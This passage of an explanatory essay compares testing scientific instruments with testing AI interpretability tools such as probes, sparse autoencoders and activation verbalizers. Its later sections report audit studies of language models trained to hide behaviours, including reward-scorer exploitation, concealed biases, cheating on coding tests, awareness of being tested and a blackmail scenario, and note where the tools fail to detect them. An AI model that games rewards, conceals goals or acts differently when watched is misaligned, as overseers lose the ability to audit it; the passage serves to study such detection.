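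*A Modest Response to Empirical Skepticism about Intuitions* (2014) questions one of Weinberg's defenses of the principle, that people already follow it, by arguing that a different principle explains many of their practices better. The history of instruments gives Weinberg only partial support. Physicists worked hard to find the errors in Weber's and OPERA's results. But biologists accepted the first electron microscope pictures of cells when they had few ways of catching mistakes, largely because the patterns were definite and fitted what they expected. A common practice can also be a bad one, since many of the same habits misled biologists into believing in the mesosome.

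### Conditions for evidence or rules for inquiry

By 2015, critics including Grundmann and Brown had convinced Weinberg that his principle was too strong. He still thought people need ways to find errors, but he now applied this requirement to how a community conducts its research, rather than to each source before anyone uses it.

He distinguished two ways of dealing with error. Mathematicians accept a result only once it is proved, so very few mistakes get in and others can safely build on it. Most scientists accept results that are only probable, so they must keep looking for the mistakes they have let in. Being able to find errors matters more the more they work this way, and also when their sources are often wrong or a few errors would overturn their conclusions.

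Philosophical theories are especially easy to overturn because they usually allow no exceptions. The philosopher Jennifer Nado imagines someone judging whether each of ten objects has the properties F and G. The person judges that all ten have both, but one object is not F and another is not G, so 18 of her 20 judgments are correct. If she concludes that everything is F, that everything is G, and that whatever is F is also G, she is wrong all three times. Weinberg adds that she could still recover if she had a way to discover the two errors later.

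On this view, philosophers can use an intuition before anyone has certified it, provided they respond to colleagues who are looking for errors. When an argument depends heavily on a new imagined case, Weinberg suggests that the philosopher quickly check the case by showing a few versions of it to a varied group of people, in different orders.

The two ways of understanding the marks have different consequences for a new instrument. Suppose a microscope gives repeatable pictures and its makers partly understand how it works, but nobody has another method or a known object to compare it with, and its pictures look equally sharp whether they are right or wrong. If every mark is a condition for having evidence, as Perrin's reading of the principle suggests, these pictures are not yet evidence. But then it is hard to see how anyone could come to trust the microscope more. Palade had a reason to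 try a second fixative on the small particles he had seen only because his first pictures were already some evidence. Seeger's looser reading, which asks for all or most of the marks, places the microscope somewhere between promising and hopeless, and doesn't say what its users should do next.

If the marks are rules for managing inquiry, the pictures count as evidence from the start, but biologists should be careful about what they build on them. Suppose they think the microscope has a 0.6 probability of working. If it works, each report is right 90% of the time, and if it doesn't, half the time. A single report then has a 0.74 chance of being correct, which is enough to justify another experiment. But if a theory depends on ten such reports, the chance that all ten are correct is only about 0.21, assuming the errors are otherwise independent. The biologists should look for a second method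 before they spend years on the theory.

The number of standards a microscope meets matters less than which errors those standards would catch. Weinberg later considered it a significant mistake that his 2007 account ignored this. In the mesosome dispute, for example, one good method that used no fixative was better evidence than any number of repeated pictures.

Sometimes people badly need such a check and none exists. Brown raised this problem, and Weinberg set it aside for philosophy because the methods of the social sciences are already available there. Users of an instrument may have no such methods, but they can still draw more modest conclusions. Weinberg suggests something similar for philosophers who can't remove the errors from their intuitions. "Tigers have four legs" is true even though some tigers have lost one, and perhaps "knowledge is justified true belief" is true in the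 same way, despite cases like Bob's. Biologists whose microscope makes occasional random errors might likewise conclude that a certain kind of cell usually contains a structure, but not that it always does. This would not protect them from an artifact that appears in nearly every picture.

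## Testing tools that read the internals of AI systems

Researchers use interpretability tools to examine the numbers inside a trained neural network and infer what those numbers represent or do. These tools are much like a new microscope with few independent checks. People want them because a network's designers specify how it learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

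A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It splits its input into words and pieces of words, called tokens, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then changes these lists, using weights learned in training. The network uses the final lists to compute how likely each possible next token is. The numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*. Gemma-2-2B, a small model that researchers often study, has 26 layers and produces 2,304 activations per token after each one.

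Biologists had to freeze or fix a bacterium before they could look inside it. An interpretability researcher can read every activation in a network exactly without disturbing it, run the same input again, and change any number. Any doubt is therefore about what the numbers mean, and an artifact of an interpretability tool is usually a meaning that came from the tool or its user rather than from the network.

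### Three tools

A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. To test whether a network distinguishes nouns from verbs, they collect its activations for words whose part of speech they know and adjust the probe until it mostly gives the right answers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products. If the probe also does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about parts of speech.

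A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need labelled examples. Many researchers think that a network represents far more concepts than it has numbers in a list, by giving each concept its own pattern across the whole list and letting the patterns overlap. This is the *superposition hypothesis*. The autoencoder, a second and much simpler network, tries to separate the patterns. It turns a list of activations *h* into a much longer list *z* that is nearly all zeros, and then tries to rebuild *h* from it:

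*z* = σ(*Wh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

Here σ is a function that sets most entries to zero, *ĥ* is the rebuilt list, and training sets the numbers in *W*, *D*, *b* and *c* so that *ĥ* is close to *h*. Each column of *D* is a pattern, or direction, which researchers call a *feature*, and the matching entry in *z* gives its strength. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B that had 73,728 features, of which 80 to 320 were active at a time. To interpret a feature, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate it most and describes what they have in common.

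Researchers can also change some of a model's activations and observe the output. They may set a feature to zero, strengthen it, or copy in activations from another input. If a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", but with "Rome" after researchers copy in a few activations from a sentence about the Colosseum, then those activations affect the answer.

### Controls with nothing to find

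A flexible enough probe can learn a task itself, even if the network has not. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this problem using ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to assign words to 45 parts of speech. They then gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. The network cannot have learned the arbitrary labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

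| Probe | Parts of speech | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes score equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could learn nonsense almost as well. Linear probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), so the first layer's small lead may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

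*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same label, so a probe does best by simply memorising. This seems right, and it means selectivity shows how much a probe could memorise, not how much of its 97% came from memorising. Later researchers have designed controls for the specific shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes did better on the real labels than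 on the shuffled ones.

Researchers can also make sure there is nothing to find by replacing the network's weights with random numbers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard statistical analysis picked out spots in the fish that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

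The study trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, a language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. The study then randomised the network 100 times and trained new probes on each version. The original probes were not significantly better than these at any layer. A randomised network has learned nothing about films, but it still turns "wonderful" into much the same pattern each time the word appears, and a probe can learn to associate that pattern with praise.

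The same test gave more encouraging results elsewhere. Probes identified parts of speech better from BERT's middle layers than from the random networks. In another model, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They explained about 45% of the variation using the model's initial lists of numbers, before any layer had changed them, and about 38% after random layers had. The trained layers eventually gave clearly better results than the random ones, so they had learned something about geography. But a researcher who compared the last layer only with guessing would have credited the layers with far too much of the probes' accuracy.

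Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied them to trained and randomised versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether marked words in other passages activated the feature. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for randomised models as for trained ones, especially with the larger models. They scored near chance only in a further control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared.

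Descriptions of features in random networks can be accurate. If a feature responds to "river", then "the word *river*" is a correct description of it, whether or not the network has learned anything. A high score is therefore not evidence that a network has learned concepts. Heap and colleagues did find one measure that distinguished trained networks from random ones. Features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, while those in random networks still responded to only one word or a few.

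Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the network intact and stopped parts of the autoencoder from learning. Their restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders. On a test of whether single features match known concepts, the restricted versions scored 0.69 and the normal ones 0.72. Calling one of the restricted versions "random" is slightly misleading, since each feature could move up to 37 degrees from its random starting direction, which leaves room to learn quite a lot. Even so, good scores on these tests are weak evidence for normal autoencoders, because the restricted versions scored nearly as well.

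Interpretability research has its greatest advantage over older sciences in controls like these. A researcher can randomise a network with a few lines of code, whereas a microscopist can photograph empty ice but cannot obtain a bacterium with the same parts and no organisation. If a trained network scores higher than each of 20 random ones, that is enough for significance at the usual 5% level, since it would happen by chance only once in 21 times.

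### Retraining the same tool

An autoencoder's weights start out random, and different starting weights can lead to different results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. They matched the features of two autoencoders as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if the directions used to read the activations and the directions used to rebuild them both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. Two with about 33,000 features each, trained on a smaller model, shared 42%. Among nine autoencoders trained on the smaller model, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the others.

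The unshared features often looked sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87, but its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to something unrelated. A user who had trained only one autoencoder would have had no reason to doubt this feature.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older and smaller model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure is higher partly because their autoencoders had only 16,384 features, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller autoencoders agree more. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features mattered less, since removing them did little harm to the rebuilt activations or the model's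 predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

The unstable features were also more consistent as a group than individually. Together, they occupied much the same region of the space of possible activations in every run, but each run divided that region differently. Suppose one run describes a three-dimensional space by three perpendicular directions, and another uses directions whose coordinates in the first run's system are (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). These are also perpendicular and describe the same space. But no direction in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any in the other, so by the 0.7 rule the two runs have no features in common. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise treats the two studies as compatible, and mentions earlier evidence that these spaces are similar even across different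 language models.

This supports using the method to find which region of activity matters, but counts against using it to list the concepts in a network. Stability also does not show that a feature is correct, because all 96 runs used the same method on the same data and could repeat the same error, as OPERA's clock did for three years.

### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can test an autoencoder on activations they have made up. Korznikov and colleagues made each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by adding together about 20 patterns from a set of 3,200. They gave the autoencoders one feature for each pattern and tuned them to use about 20 features at once.

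When all 3,200 patterns were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the lists but found almost none of the patterns. One of them found only 3. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, with some patterns much more common than others, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variation, but TopK found 43% of the patterns and the others found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. So an autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong parts. The test assumes that real activations are sums of patterns, as the superposition hypothesis says. If they aren't, there is even less reason to expect the tools to do better on a real network.

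Other tests use whole models with a planted secret. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the secret, just as LIGO's analysts once studied a fake signal without knowing it was fake. Three of the teams found the secret. Those three could study the model's internals with sparse autoencoders and other tools, but they could also search its training data. The fourth could only talk to the model. The exercise showed that a thorough audit can succeed, but not how much the autoencoders contributed, and the teams could not repeat it once they knew the answer.

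Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could start afresh each time. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to reveal it when asked. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and succeeded if one of its ten final guesses was right.

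The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58% by using another model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, without reading activations. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly worse on models trained more strongly to conceal. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group.

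The one exception was a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, on which the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 130 comparisons, and the study compared 12 tools on 56 models, so a few such gaps could easily be luck. Better evidence that the autoencoder helped is that the active features concerned AI governance and the agent went on to ask about AI policy. But the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with each of two tools that only prompted the model.

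These figures measure the tool and its user together, so the tool's errors are hard to separate from how it is used, as Weinberg would expect. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder produced features about the format of competitive programming problems. The agent failed to follow up on them, but a more capable investigator might have.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (*Pando*, 2026) tried to measure what the tools add when talking to the model doesn't help. They trained 720 models to use a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some models also learned to give the true reason for each decision, some a false reason, and some no reason. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict others.

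When a model gave its true reasons, asking it worked at least as well as any tool. When it gave false reasons or none, the best tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools estimate how much the answer would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders and methods that trace the flow of information through a network gave no reliable benefit. Much of what they detected was which facts the input contained, not which ones decided the answer. In a practical version of Cummins's dilemma, the tools are easiest to check when a model's own explanations are reliable, which is also when people need the tools least.

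All these results depend on whether a model with a planted secret resembles an ordinary one. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models by a gentler method that did less damage to their general abilities. The *logit lens*, a tool that converts activations from the middle of a network directly into word predictions, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models, its success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge. Some of the disappointing results may therefore reflect damaged models. Some training methods can also make a tool look better than it is, because they leave traces of the secret in the activations even when the model is processing unrelated text.

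Abbe's critics doubted whether his gratings resembled ordinary specimens. The same doubt is stronger for AI systems with planted behaviours. This is because light passes through a grating and a cell in the same way, but nobody knows whether a network stores a secret planted by a few thousand examples as it would store a goal that emerged gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool's benefit on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

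### What changing a feature proves

A probe may find information that the network never uses. The same problem arises in studying brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mentions that scientists can read the category of an object from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Intervention helps for the same reason that Hacking preferred interfering to only looking. If changing an activation changes the network's answer, the answer depends on that activation, at least for that input and that change.

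Determining what the component does is much harder. When neuroscientists briefly silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds immediately stop singing properly, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing apparently disrupts other regions that can function without the silenced one. Language models can also compensate, much faster than the birds do. After researchers remove one component, later components partly make up for the loss, to a degree that varies with the input. A small effect from removing a component therefore doesn't show that it was unimportant.

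*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a simple network whose input is either 0 or 1. Components A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher sets only A or only B to 0, the output doesn't change, because the other component still carries the signal. She might conclude that neither matters. Another researcher looks for the smallest part of the network that gives the right output on its own. He will find A or B, depending on which he tries first, and either one passes his test. To find out that the network uses both, someone has to set each component to 1 separately while the input is 0, which changes the output to 1 each time.

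An intervention can also produce false evidence about a model. One tool in *AuditBench* added a pattern of activity that was supposed to make the models more honest, but they then often reported faults they did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

Using a feature to control a model's output precisely does not prove that the feature is one of the network's own units. A driver can steer a car by pulling on the left side of the wheel, but the left side is not a separate part of the steering mechanism. Korznikov and colleagues used autoencoders to change one fact in a model while leaving others alone. Autoencoders with restricted learning scored 0.73 on this task, and normal ones scored 0.72.

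Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers first state what operation they think a component performs, then work out from that where an effect should appear, which quantities should change and which should not. This makes the test much harder to pass by accident. Researchers could also make an equally large change in a random direction and see whether it has the same effect. They can intervene exactly and as often as they like, an advantage few biologists have when studying living cells. But most of the evidence from these interventions is about whether a component matters, and much less is about what it does.

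### Neurons, features and the right unit

A neuron in a network is a unit whose activation is one number. Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. But whether a neuron responds to one thing or several depends partly on what people count as one thing.

People who disagree about whether neurons are meaningful may disagree partly about what to count as a unit. Suppose a neuron responds to French text and to tax forms. It responds to two different things, even though they seldom appear together because French tax forms are rare. Now suppose its activation is positive for French text and negative for tax forms. The neuron still responds to two things if it counts as one unit, but if its positive and negative activations count as separate units, each responds to only one.

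Hu and colleagues suggest treating the choice between studying single units and whole populations as a hypothesis. Neuroscientists once hoped that finding cells that respond to particular things, such as faces, would explain how the brain recognises objects. Many later turned to patterns across whole populations of cells, partly because they could still read information from a population after leaving out the individually selective cells. Yet some single units in artificial networks have clear meanings, and changing them affects the output as expected, so researchers cannot assume in advance that either approach is right.

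Neurons have an advantage as units because they are already in the network. Researchers don't have to train an autoencoder to find them, so they can't vary with its random starting numbers. This removes one source of artifacts, though people can still misdescribe a neuron. Regnault preferred air thermometers for a similar reason, and the same limit applies, since stability can't show that neurons are the network's true parts.

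Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is a single true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study molecules, cells or organs depending on the question, without asking which is the real level. They also point out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network and for what it represents. The choice between neurons and autoencoder features concerns the first meaning. Two researchers could agree that a network represents French text but disagree about whether one neuron or a thousand carry the information.

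This view seems sensible, but it raises a problem for researchers who hoped to list every feature in a model and check the list for dangerous ones. If several lists are equally good, a danger that appears as a single item on one list may be spread across many items on another. An auditor would then need to know which list suits the danger she is looking for.

### Warnings and theory

Users of sparse autoencoders can't easily tell when the tool has failed. The most obvious sign is poor reconstruction of the activations, but the tests on made-up data show that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct them fairly well with the wrong features. Plausible descriptions are no more reliable, since features that appear in only one training run can have excellent ones. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a more useful method, which predicts from a single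 run which features would reappear in another. A predictor trained on one small model worked nearly as well on larger ones. Users could treat features that it predicts won't reappear as doubtful, though it would not catch a mistake that every run makes.

Researchers also don't yet have a theory of networks as good as Abbe's theory of light. The people who design autoencoders fully understand the mathematics of these tools, but that doesn't tell them how the networks work. Autoencoders assume that the superposition hypothesis, a theory of the network, is true, and they will produce a short list of active features whether or not it is. Swijtink's worry about programs that begin with a guess at the specimen applies here.

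Researchers can make up for some of this by testing predictions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Predictiveness is unusually easy to test, because anyone with the network can run it on new inputs. For example, a researcher who thinks a feature makes a model flatter its users can write down, before running a hundred new conversations, which ones will contain flattery and how many still will when she sets the feature to zero.

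## Tools that put an AI system's internal activity into words

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features, which somebody then has to describe. Some newer tools generate descriptions automatically. Researchers insert activations from the language model under study (the *target*) into a second language model (the *reader*), which they have trained to describe those activations in English or answer questions about them. The reader usually starts as a copy of the target.

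Anyone can use such a tool, but its failures are hard to see. A language model can write fluent, plausible text about almost anything, so it can produce a sensible paragraph about an activation even when it has extracted no information from it.

### Answering questions about activations

In LatentQA, a method described by Barez and colleagues, researchers give the target model a prompt that should put something specific into its activations, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. They record the activations and have another model write a question with a known answer, such as what tone the assistant is using. They then train the reader model to produce that answer from the activations and the question.

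Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on a more varied set of about a million examples. Some were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. Others asked the reader to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations it received. Any text can supply these prediction examples because they need no labels.

The question contains a placeholder for each activation. At an early layer, the software adds the target's activation *v* to the reader's own activation *h* at that position, after scaling it to the same length:

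*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|

Karvonen and colleagues tested these oracles on models trained to conceal information. Twenty models had been trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used activations. On models that secretly followed coded instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. It also matched or beat the best prompt-only methods on two of the three kinds of secret.

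### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions they can already answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by using two models. The *verbalizer* turns an activation *h* into a short description, and the *reconstructor* turns the description back into an activation *ĥ*. Training minimizes the average of |*h* − *ĥ*|². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions from which the reconstructor can closely rebuild *h*.

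The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuild) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the rebuild gives 3, the FVE is 0.7.

This objective doesn't require readable English, so the researchers first train both models on summaries in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, guesses what a model would be attending to at some point in a text. In later training, they penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style it had at the end of this first stage. The first stage gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the later training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

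The descriptions have led to at least one discovery. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and before anything in the message plausibly suggested it. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and later found such examples. This is good evidence for the descriptions because the search could have found nothing.

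### Whether the text alone would have been enough

A description may be correct only because the tool has worked out what text the target model was processing, which the user already has. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested for *privileged information*, meaning information that people can get by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting it.

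One test used questions from earlier studies, such as what currency a country uses. A LatentQA reader built from Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly on average, and so did the ordinary model when given the text and no activations. With another model, Ministral, the reader scored 61% and the text-only version 68%. Success on these questions is therefore not evidence that a reader has found anything beyond the input.

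Li and colleagues then tested the reader on facts it had never seen. They trained targets on biographies of invented people, then gave the targets only a person's name. When the facts fitted what the name suggested, the reader got the person's country right 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, its score fell to 3%. When they also invented the countries, foods and other attributes, it scored zero on all six kinds of fact.

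Training the reader on the invented facts as well raised its average score to 24%. But in a similar test, a reader trained this way averaged 27% on activations from a target that had never learned the facts, where a faithful reader should have scored zero. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the reader did no worse when the target lacked the facts. The answers came from the tool rather than the activations, as with the portrait of Einstein averaged from noise.

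Karvonen and colleagues got better results on their own version of the test with shuffled facts. Their oracles for three open models recovered about 14% of the facts, compared with about 5% for untrained readers, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered 35%. Shuffled facts can't be guessed from names, so the improvement suggests that the oracles obtained some information from the targets. The targets could answer open questions about the facts more than 80% of the time but were near chance on yes-or-no versions, so a name alone may not have brought the facts into the activations, which could explain some of the misses.

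*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists reconstruction of the surrounding text as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that descriptions of activations can add something beyond the text itself. Bazzani and Mossing gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, either a text or descriptions of four to eight activations from that text, and asked it to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. The model did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways they phrased the question.

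The text contained the information, since the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 could extract it far more accurately by reading. The descriptions apparently revealed something the small model had computed but did not report when asked. Alternatively, the verbalizer's extra training may have just made it better at guessing about writers. To check this, researchers could train another copy for just as long to describe the text directly, and see whether its descriptions help as much.

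### What a good rebuild shows

If the descriptions contained no information about the activations, the reconstructor could do no better than guess the mean activation, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) would be zero at best. An FVE of 0.7 therefore shows that the descriptions contain a lot of information, but not that they are true. If a verbalizer always wrote "dog" for cats and "cat" for dogs, a reconstructor trained alongside it would learn the swap and rebuild the activations just as well.

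In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study of the small model Qwen2.5-7B, researchers had Claude write false descriptions for the first stage of training. The resulting autoencoder rebuilt the model's internal activity almost as well as one trained normally, with a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.68 compared with 0.70. Yet Claude judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal autoencoder. The normal autoencoder had started the second stage at 21%, so its claims became less plausible as its rebuilding improved.

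False descriptions may have worked because Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it made up the rest. When the researchers trained another autoencoder only on the paragraph about the text's ending, it still reached an FVE of 0.67. Larger models produce more accurate descriptions. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64% of claims about the theme of a text were correct, along with 28% of claims about people or things it named and 24% of claims about details. Its FVE was lower, at only 0.61, even though its descriptions were much more accurate.

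Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two models had developed a secret code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, which is good evidence that the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. But a verbalizer that swapped cats and dogs would pass the same test, because these changes would preserve the error.

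Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstructing an activation from its description tests whether the description picks out that activation, not whether it correctly explains what the activation does. They imagine a description with two parts: the state responds to words like "sorry", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part might be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the second could be false without making the reconstruction worse. They worry that people will treat such sentences as testimony, especially since Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), was subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

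The reconstructor relies slightly more on true claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated one, which Šekrst and Geld take as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how closely a claim relates to the text, not to whether it is true. All these claims were about the input text, so the result provides little evidence about claims regarding the model's reasoning.

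Interventions give better evidence about such claims. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme a line with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and changed other words to match. They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activity. At sufficient strength, the model stopped using "rabbit" as a rhyme, but it ended the line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time.

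They also used a prompt that asked for an odd number but contained a formula rewarding even ones. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, and by more than a random change did. This is more convincing than the rhyme because the edit did not mention odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state might represent the instructions rather than a belief about them. The experiment can't distinguish between the two, but an auditor would still have learned that information about the reward affected the answer.

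### Signs that the reader is guessing

Activation oracles give little warning when their answers are wrong. Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracles often guess wrongly, and often answer even when their confidence is low because they were not trained to express uncertainty. For the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, rewording a question could change the score by ten percentage points. Users could at least ask a question in several ways and distrust answers that change.

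Users of autoencoders can check claims about the input against the input itself. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for repeated themes and distrusting isolated details. This is a partial substitute for detectable margins. But the same verbalizer produces all the descriptions, so if it is biased towards reporting deception, it will do so at every token.

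Bazzani and Mossing tried to train a verbalizer not to guess. After 500 rounds of ordinary training, they added 50 in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Claims that could be checked against the text became substantially more accurate. When they used these rewards throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which is understandable because a verbalizer can avoid false claims by saying very little.

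They also tested whether the descriptions helped identify what caused a model's answer. Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. If it chose wrongly, they removed the mark and asked again to see whether the mark had influenced it. Another model then tried to determine whether the mark had influenced Qwen3-8B from a description of the activation at the mark. Neither their improved methods nor training beyond the first 100 rounds made the descriptions more useful for this task, perhaps because the activation did not contain that information.

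On some other tests, scores rose early in training and then fell while the rebuild kept improving. A developer who watched only the FVE would have trained the tool past its peak on those tests.

### From audits to monitors

Auditors want to know whether a model recognises that it is being tested, because it might behave differently in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced descriptions of Opus 4.6's internal activity at 50 tokens in each response, and flagged the response if any description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 tests. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested in its output.

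This rule could easily produce false alarms. If 1% of descriptions wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, the rule would flag 39% of ordinary responses. It flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing tests. That is encouraging, but with so few transcripts, the true rate could be as high as about 14%.

The flags also became more common when the researchers pushed the model's activity towards awareness of testing, and tended to become less common when they made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial-sounding prompts would behave the same way. Researchers could check this by giving the model ordinary requests written in the style of a test.

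Finding no sign of a problem in the descriptions is weaker evidence than finding one. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than the model's own output did. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to an explicit mention of testing did not report this awareness.

In another exercise, AI agents investigated a version of Haiku 3.5 with the same planted secret as the model that four human teams audited in 2025. Its training had included documents about an invented Oxford study of errors in the models that score AI answers. Agents with an autoencoder of this kind could find the secret without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had been trained on the same documents. Given what Li and colleagues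 found, some of its mentions of the study might have come from that training rather than from the activations. Those mentions were still correct here because the target had the same training. Running the verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would show how often it mentions the study when the target was not trained on those documents.

Developers also change their models often, and a tool trained on one version may not work as well on the next. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders lose little of their FVE on lightly retrained copies of the original target model. But an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when its descriptions contain false claims, so developers would still need to repeat the accuracy tests.

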